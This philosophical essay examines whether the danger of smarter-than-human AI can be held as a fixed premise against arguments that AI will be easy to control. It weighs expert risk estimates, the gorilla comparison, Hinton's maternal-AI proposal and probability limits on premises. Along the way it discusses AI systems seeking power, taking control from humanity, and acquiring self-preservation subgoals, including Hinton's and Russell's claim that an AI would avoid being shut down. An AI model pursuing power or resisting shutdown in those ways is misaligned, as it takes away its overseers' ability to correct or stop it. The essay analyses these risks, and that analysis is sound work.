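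His reasons suggest that he is more worried than he was. He does not think Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem, and he says that working it out in detail made him more pessimistic. He says this might be enough, but concludes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to develop superintelligence with today's knowledge. He defends this very demanding caution by comparing a double-digit risk of disaster with the technology's benefits, without claiming that disaster is the likely outcome.

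### Certain enough or strong enough

No reading of the claim that smarter-than-human agents are dangerous seems both certain enough to hold as a fixed premise and strong enough to refute optimistic arguments.

The clearest example of an overly weak reading is that people should be careful with a new kind of agent that might be much more capable than they are. Almost anyone can accept this, including Pope and Belrose, and it gives us no reason to think that any of their premises is false.

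The stronger readings need much more support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a similar gap in the argument that AI systems will seek power. It is easy to show that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. It is harder to show that many agents would therefore pursue power, and harder still to show that they would pursue so much of it that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI system might find power useful and still care too much about other things to take it from everyone else.

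Thorstad applies the same test to misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would not make it a threat to humanity. The argument depends on a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that cares so much about something else that disempowering humans seems worth it. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not show that such systems are likely.

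Thorstad's supporting evidence is uneven. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but its answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad's logical point does not depend on the experiment. Anyone who says that loss of control is likely must explain why these systems would want *that much* power, and showing that power is useful does not explain it.

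Thorstad has a weaker case against serious risk. He presents Carlsmith's premises as flat statements, but Carlsmith gave the premise about power-seeking a 65% probability and the one about disempowerment 40%. An argument can fail to show that something is likely and still leave a substantial chance that it is true. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly found the evidence at the time "concerning but inconclusive" on extreme forms of power-seeking. Such evidence is a reason to worry, but it cannot justify treating likely loss as a premise that no argument could overturn.

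Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI vary widely. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. Hinton and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both call such numbers wild guesses, and Hinton says that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling". LeCun still thinks that AI is much less likely than nuclear war to destroy us.

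We can't tell from these figures who accepts likely loss, because that claim is conditional. Someone could see a 60% chance that humans would lose control if the problems stayed unsolved, but only a 30% chance that people would go ahead without solving them. If they saw no other danger, their overall estimate would be 18%, close to Hinton's. Even so, it would be hard to call either of the stronger claims settled when people who have thought about AI for decades disagree this much.

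### Moving from one reading to another

One bad way to escape the dilemma is to use a weak reading when defending the claim and a strong one when applying it. Suppose an optimist explains why AI will be easy to control, and a critic answers that this must be wrong because humans will obviously lose control of anything smarter than they are. When asked why this is obvious, the critic says only that nobody should be relaxed about creating a superior intelligence, and the optimist agrees. The critic then rejects the optimist's argument as though the optimist had agreed that humans will lose control.

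Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a medieval castle whose owners lived and worked in an enclosed yard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. Here the critic defends the claim that caution is warranted when questioned, then returns to the claim that loss is likely. This need not be dishonest, because the word "dangerous" covers both claims, and a person who believes both may not notice which one they have just defended.

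Thorstad finds a related step in the academic literature. In 2012 Nick Bostrom wrote that gaining certain things would help an agent with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad says that many later writers define their thesis as the first half of this sentence, and assume or argue that the second half follows. The first half is much easier to believe. Bostrom stated the inference openly, so readers can challenge it, which is harder when the same word covers both claims.

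A quotation that supports a weak claim can also seem to support a stronger one. *The Problem*, published by MIRI, quotes two of Hinton's estimates, neither of which goes as far as MIRI's forecast. MIRI argues for that forecast separately, so its case doesn't rest on Hinton's authority. But a reader who remembered only that a famous scientist had warned about extinction might think he supported MIRI's forecast.

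The public discussion in September 2026 shows how easily this can happen. After a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as going on to put the probability at more than 10% within a decade. He said that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about a future superintelligence, which nobody yet had a plan to align. The number he gave makes clear that he was asserting a serious risk, although his first sentence sounds like a prediction of doom.

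Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that week, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. A 10% chance of everyone dying is enough to justify alarm. But claiming that chance exists is different from claiming that we will probably die, and it is consistent with an argument that humans will probably keep control.

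Optimists can make the same kind of mistake in reverse. Someone who shows that present methods are not almost certain to fail has refuted the claim that loss is nearly certain. If they conclude that there is nothing to worry about, they also dismiss the weaker claim that the risk is serious, which their argument may not address.

### Can a modest claim be enough?

The best reply to the dilemma is that reading the claim as one about serious risk avoids both problems. On this reading, the probability of losing control is almost certainly too high to ignore, which is enough to rebut anyone who is confident that control will be easy. We can know that 0.01% is too low without knowing whether the right figure is 5% or 50%.

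Disagreement among experts supports this reply. A reader who is 90% sure the sceptics are right that there is no risk, but gives a 10% chance to a pessimist's view that the risk is 90%, should put the overall risk at 9%. To bring it below 1%, they would have to be about 99% sure that the pessimist was wrong. Very few people could justify that much confidence about a technology that does not exist yet. Hinton may be right that the numbers are guesses, but in that case nobody knows that the risk is tiny.

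This argument works only if the reader has some independent reason to take the pessimist seriously. Otherwise it would support any confident prophecy. If a sect announced a 90% chance that the world would end next year, we should not give it a one-in-ten chance of being right. Carlsmith also gave two reasons to discount views like his: detailed visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both and still arrived at about 5%. The case for danger also rests on reasons that critics can examine, so it deserves much more weight than the sect's announcement.

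The reply therefore succeeds against an optimist who claims that the risk is practically zero. It is less useful against a careful optimist, because "too high to ignore" does not specify a number. If 1% is enough, serious risk is very hard to deny, but it refutes nothing in Pope and Belrose's essay, since they already accept a risk of about 1%. If the threshold is 10%, serious risk contradicts their estimate but is no longer nearly certain, since Carlsmith himself put the risk below 10% in 2021 after writing a long report on the subject. Someone who holds serious risk fixed needs to say which number they mean, and the higher it is, the more they will need to argue for it.

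## The comparison with gorillas and other less capable species

People who want to explain the danger quickly often talk about gorillas. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but people decide whether gorillas have any forest left to live in. If humans have this power because of their minds, machines with better minds might one day decide what happens to humans.

Russell wrote the best-known version of this comparison in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces. He thinks anyone can see why it "could be a bad idea" to build something cleverer than its maker. People know that they control other species because of their intelligence, he says, so the thought of anything more intelligent, whether a robot or an alien, immediately gives them "a queasy feeling". About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally started the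 line that led to humans. Russell expects that gorillas, if they could tell us, would take a very negative view of the result, since their species has essentially no future "beyond that which we deign to allow".

Russell ends by asking whether humans can avoid the same position. Other people have turned his question into an argument with a definite answer. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out this second species argument in four statements, roughly as follows:

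1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans are better at thinking and coordinating.
2. So if another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, it will come to dominate us in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be a species of that kind.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The step from the first statement to the second is the boldest. It generalizes from how one species came to dominate to what any more capable species would do, based on a single example. The phrase "in the same way" is also vague, because humans treat other species in very different ways. We have wiped some out, and we farm others, keep a few as pets, and ignore many. Domination also might not be a catastrophe for the dominated species. In a longer version of the argument, AI Impacts adds a separate claim that the future would lose most of its value.

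### Where human dominance comes from

According to Transpolitica, people avoid being overwhelmed by gorillas, elephants and tigers by using tools such as spears and tranquilliser guns, gathering in groups, and outwitting the animals. Only outwitting them depends directly on how clever the person facing the animal is. A ranger with a tranquilliser gun relies on chemists and gunmakers she has never met, and she probably couldn't make the drug or the gun herself.

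Carlsmith thinks that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on how people struggle when they cannot learn from a culture.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes the same point with two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who may need all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is much less clever than Alice, but he has inherited the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, and he has banks and instant messages, which let huge numbers of strangers work together. A genius in Bob's town lives much as Bob does. On this view, a human-level mind achieves almost nothing by itself, which AI Impacts describes as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

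Other animals also give us reason to doubt that intelligence brings power. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants, which are much more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to have dominated them. If every gain in intelligence brought a gain in power, we would also expect crows to dominate pigeons, but they don't.

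These cases count against a smooth relationship between intelligence and power, but they are compatible with a threshold. Intelligence may give a species little control until its members can teach each other well enough for knowledge to build up over generations, and a great deal of control after that. On this view, humans are the only species to have crossed the threshold. Speaking, teaching and planning together are also mental abilities, and chimpanzees with access to human books would still not develop human technology. Culture therefore looks more like the means by which human intelligence produced power than a rival explanation for that power.

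Someone who defends the first statement in this way has to apply the same standard to AI. If humans dominate because they can learn, teach and cooperate, an AI system needs all of these abilities, not just excellence at one. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better than any human at sums but does not dominate anyone. Russell notes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, even for strings of digits, but still depend on us.

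Carlsmith thinks that AI systems could have all of these abilities. He accepts that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, but replies that AI agents can also form groups and use and invent technology. They would even have some advantages, since programs are much easier to copy than brains and can share information more easily.

AI Impacts partly agrees. AI systems can read much of what humanity knows on the internet. But people also inherit knowledge by copying each other's habits, and they benefit from work that went into things they own, such as factories, even though it may never have been written down. AI Impacts' best guess is still that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating. If so, they would be in an even stronger position than one would expect from comparing individual minds.

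The objection from culture does change how much AI it would take to dominate us. According to AI Impacts, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we should not expect a machine slightly cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society. AI Impacts thinks that AI systems which together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million of today's civilisations probably could. Most of the interesting possibilities lie between these, and we cannot work out from a comparison with gorillas where the danger begins.

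### When greater ability leads to control

Even if human dominance comes from abilities that AI could share, it is a further claim that any more capable group will dominate a less capable one.

The best evidence for this is what humans have done to other large animals. Russell mentions the species that survive only because we allow it, and those we have already wiped out. Many of the largest mammals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, although scientists still dispute how much a changing climate contributed. The human role is clearer with rhinos, which hunters drove close to extinction for their horns. Buyers wanted the horns as medicine, and nobody needed to hate rhinos for this to happen. People who worry about AI similarly fear that a stronger side could destroy a weaker one while pursuing some other aim.

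But even here human control has limits, as Carlsmith notes. Cities have tried for centuries to get rid of their rats and have not succeeded.

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski gives examples of animals resisting more intelligent humans. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded an unwilling cat to get into its carrier, even if he had devoted his career to studying cats. Einstein could have tried force, but his intelligence would not have helped him, and the cat might have done well against him. Ceglowski also describes how Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against its emus in the 1930s. In his telling, the emus scattered, avoided pitched battles and won.

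Ceglowski's joking examples of the cat and the emus show that a clever creature can fail at a particular task because a much less clever one won't cooperate. They show less about who is in charge. The cat may win the fight over the carrier, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has kittens. The emus survived a small campaign, but they had no control over Australia's future. Ceglowski thinks that with a large enough gap in intelligence, an AI might be no more able to think like a human than we are to think like a cat. This is possible, but AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can argue with us in our own languages, while cats have no writing for us to learn from.

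AI Impacts also looks for the effect among people and finds it small. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. A defender of the second species argument could reply that people are too similar for this to mean much. AI Impacts answers that human ability varies widely in chess, where about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst. It guesses that amateur play is 400 to 2,800 points above random moves.

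This is fair evidence that intelligence is only one source of power among people. But a brilliant person depends on the same farms, police and power stations as everyone else, and she is only one person. A large population of brilliant machines might not depend on us in the same way.

Colonial history is a more serious counterexample. AI Impacts points out that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. The colonisers dominated with better weapons and organisation, but other people could acquire these advantages. Many leaders of independence movements had studied at the colonial powers' universities and used what they learned to end colonial rule. Gorillas have no way to acquire humans' advantages. The colonial powers also relied heavily on local workers and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate.

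A count of countries also leaves out some of the worst cases. Aboriginal Australians and the native peoples of North America lost most of their land to settlers and never regained independence. Where colonisers wanted land more than labour, they had less reason to keep the people who lived on it.

Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes Hinton as saying that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He has repeated the example several times since 2025. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports on an October 2026 talk in Tenerife, where he explained how the control works. A baby's crying can determine what its mother does, because her instincts push her to look after it. Hinton thinks a superintelligence with a similar instinct could be designed to keep it, even if it could rewrite its own code.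 A mother might want to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

This is an unusual kind of control. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it cannot stop her from having it vaccinated or overrule her on anything she thinks important. If control means being able to correct, stop or overrule, the mother has it, and the baby is lucky that she is devoted to her child. Hinton acknowledges how unequal the relationship would be. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our* quotes a slide from his Toronto talk saying that the AI mothers should want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential". The example gives us some reason to hope that life under a superior intelligence could be good, but much less reason to think that we would still be in charge.

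Hinton's list of examples also seems too short. An elected minister can dismiss an adviser much cleverer than she is, and a patient can refuse an operation that the surgeon recommends. But they can do this because other people, many as clever as the adviser or the surgeon, will uphold their decisions. If the adviser were cleverer than everyone in the country put together, and did not care about the law, dismissal might have little effect.

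Pets, like babies, do well because people are fond of them. But it is not enough for the stronger side to want you around. Chickens outnumber people because people like to eat them, and most live in conditions that nobody would choose. Hinton said in Tenerife, according to ABC Color, that we think we are more intelligent than chickens and therefore do not consider them worthy of rights.

Whether weaker groups did well or badly depended mainly on what the stronger side wanted and whether its advantage lasted. Rhinos suffered because people wanted their horns and cared little about rhinos, while babies and pets thrive because somebody loves them. Beetles have little to fear from elephants, because elephants want nothing that beetles have. Colonised countries escaped partly because they could catch up with the stronger side, but no other species has caught up with humans.

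Humans could not expect to catch up with a superintelligence, because it would also be better than us at learning. Our future would depend mostly on what it wanted, at least once it no longer needed our help. We cannot learn from the animal cases what it would want.

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) restates the second species argument as four claims: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans; these systems will be agents with large, long-term goals; those goals will by default conflict with what we want; and such systems would gain control of humanity's future. Ngo was most confident in the first claim. He judged each later claim on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and was next most confident that misaligned agents would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would have large, long-term goals.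 The comparison with gorillas is some evidence that a superior intelligence could gain control, but it is no evidence for the two claims about goals, which Ngo found most doubtful.

### Whether AI is like a species

The word "species" makes some of these claims about goals seem more plausible than they are. Every animal in the comparison inherited drives that helped its ancestors survive and breed. Ngo writes that humans succeeded through their "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence, and would not have succeeded without that drive. Developers do not have to build such a drive into a machine. Ngo also acknowledges that his arguments about the goals of AI may rely too much on treating it as though it were human.

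Hinton and Russell think machines would acquire something similar anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that Hinton predicts smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Russell says a machine need not mind dying, but would still avoid it, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". If they are right, a machine could act to preserve itself as an animal does without sharing an animal's evolutionary history. This argument is about planning, so it does not depend on the comparison with gorillas.

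The word also suggests that AI systems would all be on the same side. Currently, competing companies own them and rent them to customers whose interests often conflict. AI Impacts points out that AI systems have less opportunity to build up power of their own if their owners keep all the money the systems earn. People could also refuse to let AI systems vote or hold property, whereas gorillas had no similar control over early humans.

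AI Impacts also worries that the usual case for AI risk would prove too much, because it would also apply to corporations. Large corporations have goals, seek power, and can do things no individual could, but people manage to live with them. Carlsmith answers that corporations consist of humans, so human abilities limit what they can do and human values guide them in important ways. A corporation with no humans in it would lack both restraints. This seems right, but it means superior ability isn't enough to make something dangerous, so we also need to know what limits and guides it.

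The most important difference between AI and a new species is that people are making AI. Developers can design, train and test their systems, keeping the gentle ones and discarding the rest, which gorillas' ancestors could not do with early humans. The Taipei Times (2024) treats this difference as a reason to worry more, because gorillas' ancestors produced their rivals by chance and humans risk doing it on purpose. But people who do something on purpose can usually also do it carefully, or stop. Russell, in *Human Compatible*, compares the arrival of superintelligence with that of a superior alien civilisation, but adds that AI, "unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say".

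The optimistic arguments are mainly about whether training gives developers enough control. But having some control already weakens the comparison, because none of the earlier cases involved it and this difference could easily change the result. Breeding is the closest thing to AI training in the animal world, and Carlsmith mentions it as a way humans already create new agents. Breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs, which have remained under human control. However, the breeders were always more intelligent than the dogs and could see whether they were behaving as intended, while a person training a superintelligence would have neither advantage.

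Carlsmith takes a similar view. He grants that people can steer much of the process, but adds in a footnote that whether our control will be adequate is "a substantially further question". He also finds the similarities between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering", which is understandable given that evolution selected people for having descendants and people invented contraception.

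The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines a case that natural history lacks, in which a less capable species shapes a more capable one. He writes a series of fictional memoirs about humans who are aligned to ants, to show that the difficulty "appears fundamental". He suggests that many proposed methods for aligning AI may fall badly short when applied to superintelligence, or that perhaps the people who propose them are tacitly imagining an AI that is less far above us than we are above ants. Fiction can't show what would really happen, but it helps make clear that "more capable than humans" covers a huge range. A developer who can steer a system slightly cleverer than she is may have no idea how to steer one that is as far above her as she is above an ant.

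Hinton accepts both the comparison and the reply to it. He thinks superior machines are dangerous, but also that how people make them could decide the outcome. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that he said in August 2026 that he doesn't believe people can keep control of AI "in the simple way of just outthinking them". He therefore accepts that cunning, which has worked well for us against gorillas and tigers, will fail against AI. But he still hopes developers can decide what these machines care about while they have the chance. According to ABC Color, he thinks little time is left to intervene while people still understand the systems. In Toronto he called maternal AI "the best I can do here, so far", and when an audience member asked about human extinction, he said he "optimistically" put the risk below 15%, as BetaKit reports.

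### What the comparison is for

How much these flaws matter depends on what someone uses the comparison for. If she believes in the danger *because* of the gorillas, she has inferred her belief from other claims, and without further evidence it can be no firmer than they are.

Suppose she is 80% sure that humans dominate through abilities that AI could also have. Given that, she is 80% sure that a group with superior abilities would dominate us. Given both, she is 80% sure that AI is enough like a species for the rule to apply. The comparison then supports a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, that AI will dominate humans. To reach 90%, she would need to be about 97% sure of each step, which would be very hard to justify because some colonies became independent and gorillas didn't train humans the way humans train AI.

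A 51% chance that smarter-than-human agents are dangerous would be terrifying, but someone who infers the danger from a comparison with gorillas and other less capable species cannot treat it as a fixed premise, as G. E. Moore treated his belief that he had hands. New findings about those species could weaken the inference, whereas Moore's belief did not depend on any such comparison.

Another person might believe in the danger for different reasons and mention gorillas only to illustrate it. A physics teacher does something similar when comparing an electric current to water in a pipe. A pupil who objects that electricity does not pour out of a cut wire has found a limit of the comparison but hasn't refuted anything the teacher believes about electricity. Similarly, the fact that gorillas did not train humans would make gorillas a poor illustration without making AI any safer.

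Carlsmith seems to use the comparison mainly in this way, since he calls it an intuition pump and continues to worry after granting the best objection to it. Ngo uses a different illustration, from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth within the next century. We might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but we would still expect their arrival to matter enormously and work hard to make it go well. This example does not depend on any theory about why humans dominate other animals. It also supports less, since it gives us a reason to prepare for the aliens but not to think they will conquer us. Ngo warns against using it to argue that AI safety would still be a major priority if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%.

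Russell's use of the gorillas is harder to interpret. He says that the thought of a superior intelligence "immediately" makes us queasy, as though no reasoning were involved. But he introduces the feeling with "so", right after saying that our control over other species results from our intelligence. If we feel uneasy because we accept that explanation, our unease depends on the first statement of the second species argument, and it should weaken if Alice and Bob persuade us that the explanation is wrong.

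A person who is unsure whether their worry about AI rests on the comparison with gorillas could imagine a biologist convincing them that humans came to dominate gorillas through something no machine could ever have. If they would then stop worrying, they had inferred the danger from the comparison, but if they would be just as worried, their belief must rest on something else, which they would need to state.

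## How a firmly held premise can defeat an argument for easy control

A Moorean shift about AI would be simple for someone certain of the danger, but hardly anyone is. Most people who find an optimistic argument appealing are not certain of its premises either. They might be 95% confident in each premise and 90% confident in the danger. We need some simple probability theory to work out whether they can hold all these beliefs at once and, if not, how much confidence they must give up.

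### How doubt passes from premises to conclusion

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, the philosopher Edgington (1995) describes a student, John, who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John then meets Bright hurrying the other way to an appointment, concludes that Dullard will be lecturing, and goes to the pub. The notice could be mistaken, and Bright could be lying, so John might be wrong. But if he is nearly sure of both premises, there is a limit to how unsure he can be of his conclusion.

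The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. So the chance that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the chance that some premise is false, and that chance cannot exceed the premises' separate uncertainties added together. If John gives each of his two premises a 1% chance of being false, he must think it at least 98% likely that Dullard will lecture. With *u* for uncertainty, *C* for the conclusion and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ for the premises, the rule is:

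*u*(*C*) ≤ *u*(*A*₁) + *u*(*A*₂) + … + *u*(*A*ₙ)

Edgington says that the philosopher Ernest Adams first recognised how important this is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes had first established the result in 1966.

Edgington illustrates it with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. The matches represent two premises with probabilities of 90% and 80%, and the overlap is the probability that both are true.

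The rule describes the worst case, in which the premises never fail together. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine deliberately avoid assuming that errors are independent, because that would be a further claim about the world. If four premises at 95% *are* independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81.5%, whereas the rule guarantees only 80%. The gap is small here, but it grows as the premises become less probable.

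A long argument can have an unlikely conclusion even if each of its premises is very likely. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose, but it would be absurd to conclude that they all will. Similarly, twenty premises that are each 95% likely don't guarantee any minimum probability for the conclusion, because their uncertainties add up to 100%. A reader could therefore remain unconvinced by a twenty-premise argument for easy control without having any firm belief about the danger.

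The rule also requires that the conclusion follow from the premises. Suppose you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Edgington points out that you must then be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if you are just as sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and that John will beat Sue, it doesn't follow that Mary will beat Sue, so you can have any degree of confidence that she will.

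In many optimistic arguments, the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true. For example, a control method that works on today's systems might not work on a superintelligence. Kyburg (2013) shows in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* that such an argument can in principle be made valid by moving all its uncertainty into the premises. Here the optimist would add a premise that the method will carry over, and the reader would assign that premise a probability. Kyburg objects that people do not argue this way, but adding the premise does make the optimist state the doubtful step openly.

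### Four premises against a 90% belief

Suppose an optimist offers four premises: developers can inspect and adjust their systems thoroughly, this lets them give a system the objectives they want, the same methods will work on superintelligence, and everyone who builds one will use them. Suppose also that if all four are true, humans will keep control without unusual effort. A reader gives each premise a 95% chance of being true. The chances of each being false add up to 20%, so she must give easy control at least an 80% chance.

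She is also 90% sure of a danger that is incompatible with easy control, so she can put easy control at 10% at most and has to change something. If she keeps her belief in the danger, her uncertainties about the four premises must add up to at least 90%, an average of 22.5% each. Her average confidence in the premises must therefore fall from 95% to 77.5% or less. She does not have to lower them all equally. If she trusted the engineering but not the companies, she could leave the first three premises at 95% and cut the last one to 25%.

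She can keep an average confidence of at most 77.5% in the four premises. If they are independent and equally probable, each has to fall to about 56%, because the chance that all four are true is then about 10%. If they are all true or all false together, each has to fall to 10%.

Before the revision, she was more confident in each premise than in the danger. Rinard writes in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* that an argument "is only as strong as its weakest premise", but an argument with several uncertain premises can be weaker than that. The right comparison is between her confidence in the danger and her confidence that all four premises are true, which might be only 80%. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) proves a related limit, that statements held at 95% confidence can contradict each other only if there are at least twenty of them. The four premises and the danger contradict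 each other and are only five statements, so she cannot be 95% confident in all of them.

She can reject the argument and still think that each premise is probably true. Edgington mentions a similar case, the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every statement in her book but is sure that she has made a mistake somewhere. People who reject an optimistic argument before they can say what is wrong with it need not be confused, as long as they admit some doubt about the premises.

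The result is different for someone who says only that the chance of losing control is at least 10%. She can put the chance of easy control as high as 90%, and if she gives each of the four premises a 95% chance, she must put it at 80% or more. Any figure from 80% to 90% meets both conditions, so she can keep all her estimates, and her belief in a serious risk gives her no reason to reject any premise.

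If she gives each premise 99%, the conflict returns. The uncertainties then add up to only 4%, so easy control must be at least 96% likely, which is more than the 90% she allows. To keep her view of the risk, she would have to lower her confidence in the premises to 97.5% on average. That small change may be hard to justify if the evidence for the premises is very good.

The following limits apply to any valid argument for easy control with four premises:

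| Probability of losing control | Easy control, at most | Average premise, at most | Each premise, at most, if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 77.5% | 56.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 75.25% | 31.6% |

Hinton put the existential risk above 50% in a remark that MIRI quotes. Someone who agreed, and who expected the catastrophe to come through loss of control, could give four such premises 80% each and still think the conclusion was probably false. Nobody's confidence is this exact, and Edgington, who calls such numbers an idealisation, warns against results that depend on small differences between them. But no plausible rounding would make 95% confidence in each premise consistent with 90% confidence in the danger.

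An optimist can make an argument much harder to resist by supporting its conclusion in more than one way. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. It would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, because a single wrong answer could make that false. But it seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, since this does not depend on any one answer.

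Similarly, suppose either of two methods would be enough to control a superintelligence. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that control is easy must give each method at most a 10% chance of working. Finding a flaw in one method would not justify her estimate if she still thought the other was likely to work.

### Weighting a belief heavily or fixing it

The reader's 90% can change. When she hears a good argument for easy control, she learns that one exists, which may itself be evidence.

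Suppose she starts by giving easy control a 10% chance. She also thinks a good argument for it, meaning one that survives a careful search for mistakes, is five times as likely to exist if control is easy as if it isn't. Out of 100 possible futures, control is easy in 10. Suppose a good argument exists in half of those 10, which is 5, and in a tenth of the other 90, which is 9. Once she has found a good argument, only these 14 futures remain possible, and control is easy in 5 of them. She should therefore raise her estimate from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%.

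She still thinks the danger is more likely than not, at about 64%, and she may still reject the argument. She can now do so if its premises average no more than about 84%, rather than 77.5%. A second, equally strong argument with unrelated premises would raise her probability of easy control to about 74%, and she should then change her mind.

A heavily weighted belief in the danger takes strong evidence to overturn, but every piece of good evidence counts. Someone who holds the danger *fixed* refuses to update. She gives easy control a 10% chance before the first argument and the same 10% after the tenth. She may describe herself as 90% sure of the danger, but no evidence changes her mind, which is how a person who is 100% sure should behave. If she gave easy control no chance, even an argument a million times more likely to exist if control were easy could not raise her estimate above zero.

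People who fix the belief may also not notice that they can no longer count the lack of good arguments for easy control as evidence. Pessimists sometimes say that if AI were easy to control, somebody would have made a good case for it by now. With the numbers above, this is reasonable. A good argument is missing in 5 of the 10 easy futures and in 81 of the other 90, so failing to find one should lower the probability of easy control from 10% to about 6%. But a person can count the lack of good arguments as evidence only if she would also have counted their existence, so someone who would have stayed at 10% after reading a good argument should also stay there after reading a bad one.

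*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) discusses a similar contrast drawn by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Kelly defends selective scrutiny, which means examining evidence against your beliefs more closely than evidence for them. He contrasts it with "Kripkean Dogmatism", which means dismissing contrary evidence by reflex. The name refers to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. If you know that something is true, you know that any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems you can ignore all such evidence. The usual reply is that new evidence can make you less justified in your belief, so that you no longer know it.

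A person who strongly believes in the danger could reasonably spend an evening looking for the flaw in an optimistic argument. If she finds none, she should become less sure of the danger, whereas a dogmatist would not look at all. But if she examines ten optimistic arguments closely and ten pessimistic ones casually, she will probably find more mistakes in the optimistic ones, even if both sets are equally bad. She should allow for this before treating the mistakes as support for her view.

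Sometimes only a small update is right. The rise from 10% to 36% assumed that a good argument was five times as likely to exist if easy control was true. If clever people could produce an equally convincing argument in either case, she would learn very little from finding one. If the argument were only 1.2 times as likely to exist when control is easy, she should move from 10% to about 12%.

Persuasive arguments about AI are often easy to produce. A company with billions of dollars at stake can pay people to write reassuring essays, an author who wants attention can write a frightening book, and a chatbot can write a fluent case for either side in a minute. Readers without much technical knowledge find it hard to tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good. They are right not to change their minds with every essay, but they should be just as cautious about essays that argue AI is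 dangerous. They should give much more weight to a method that had repeatedly predicted how new systems would behave before anyone trained them, because such a record is hard to fake.

### When the shift is sound

A patent examiner can reject drawings of a perpetual-motion machine without finding the mistake in them. She knows that energy is conserved from an enormous number of measurements that have nothing to do with the inventor's claims. She is just as sure of it after looking at the drawings, and if energy is conserved, the machine cannot work. A Moorean shift about AI is sound if it meets the same three conditions: the support for the danger is independent of the disputed premises, the person has reassessed the danger after hearing the argument, and the danger, as she understands it, contradicts the argument's conclusion.

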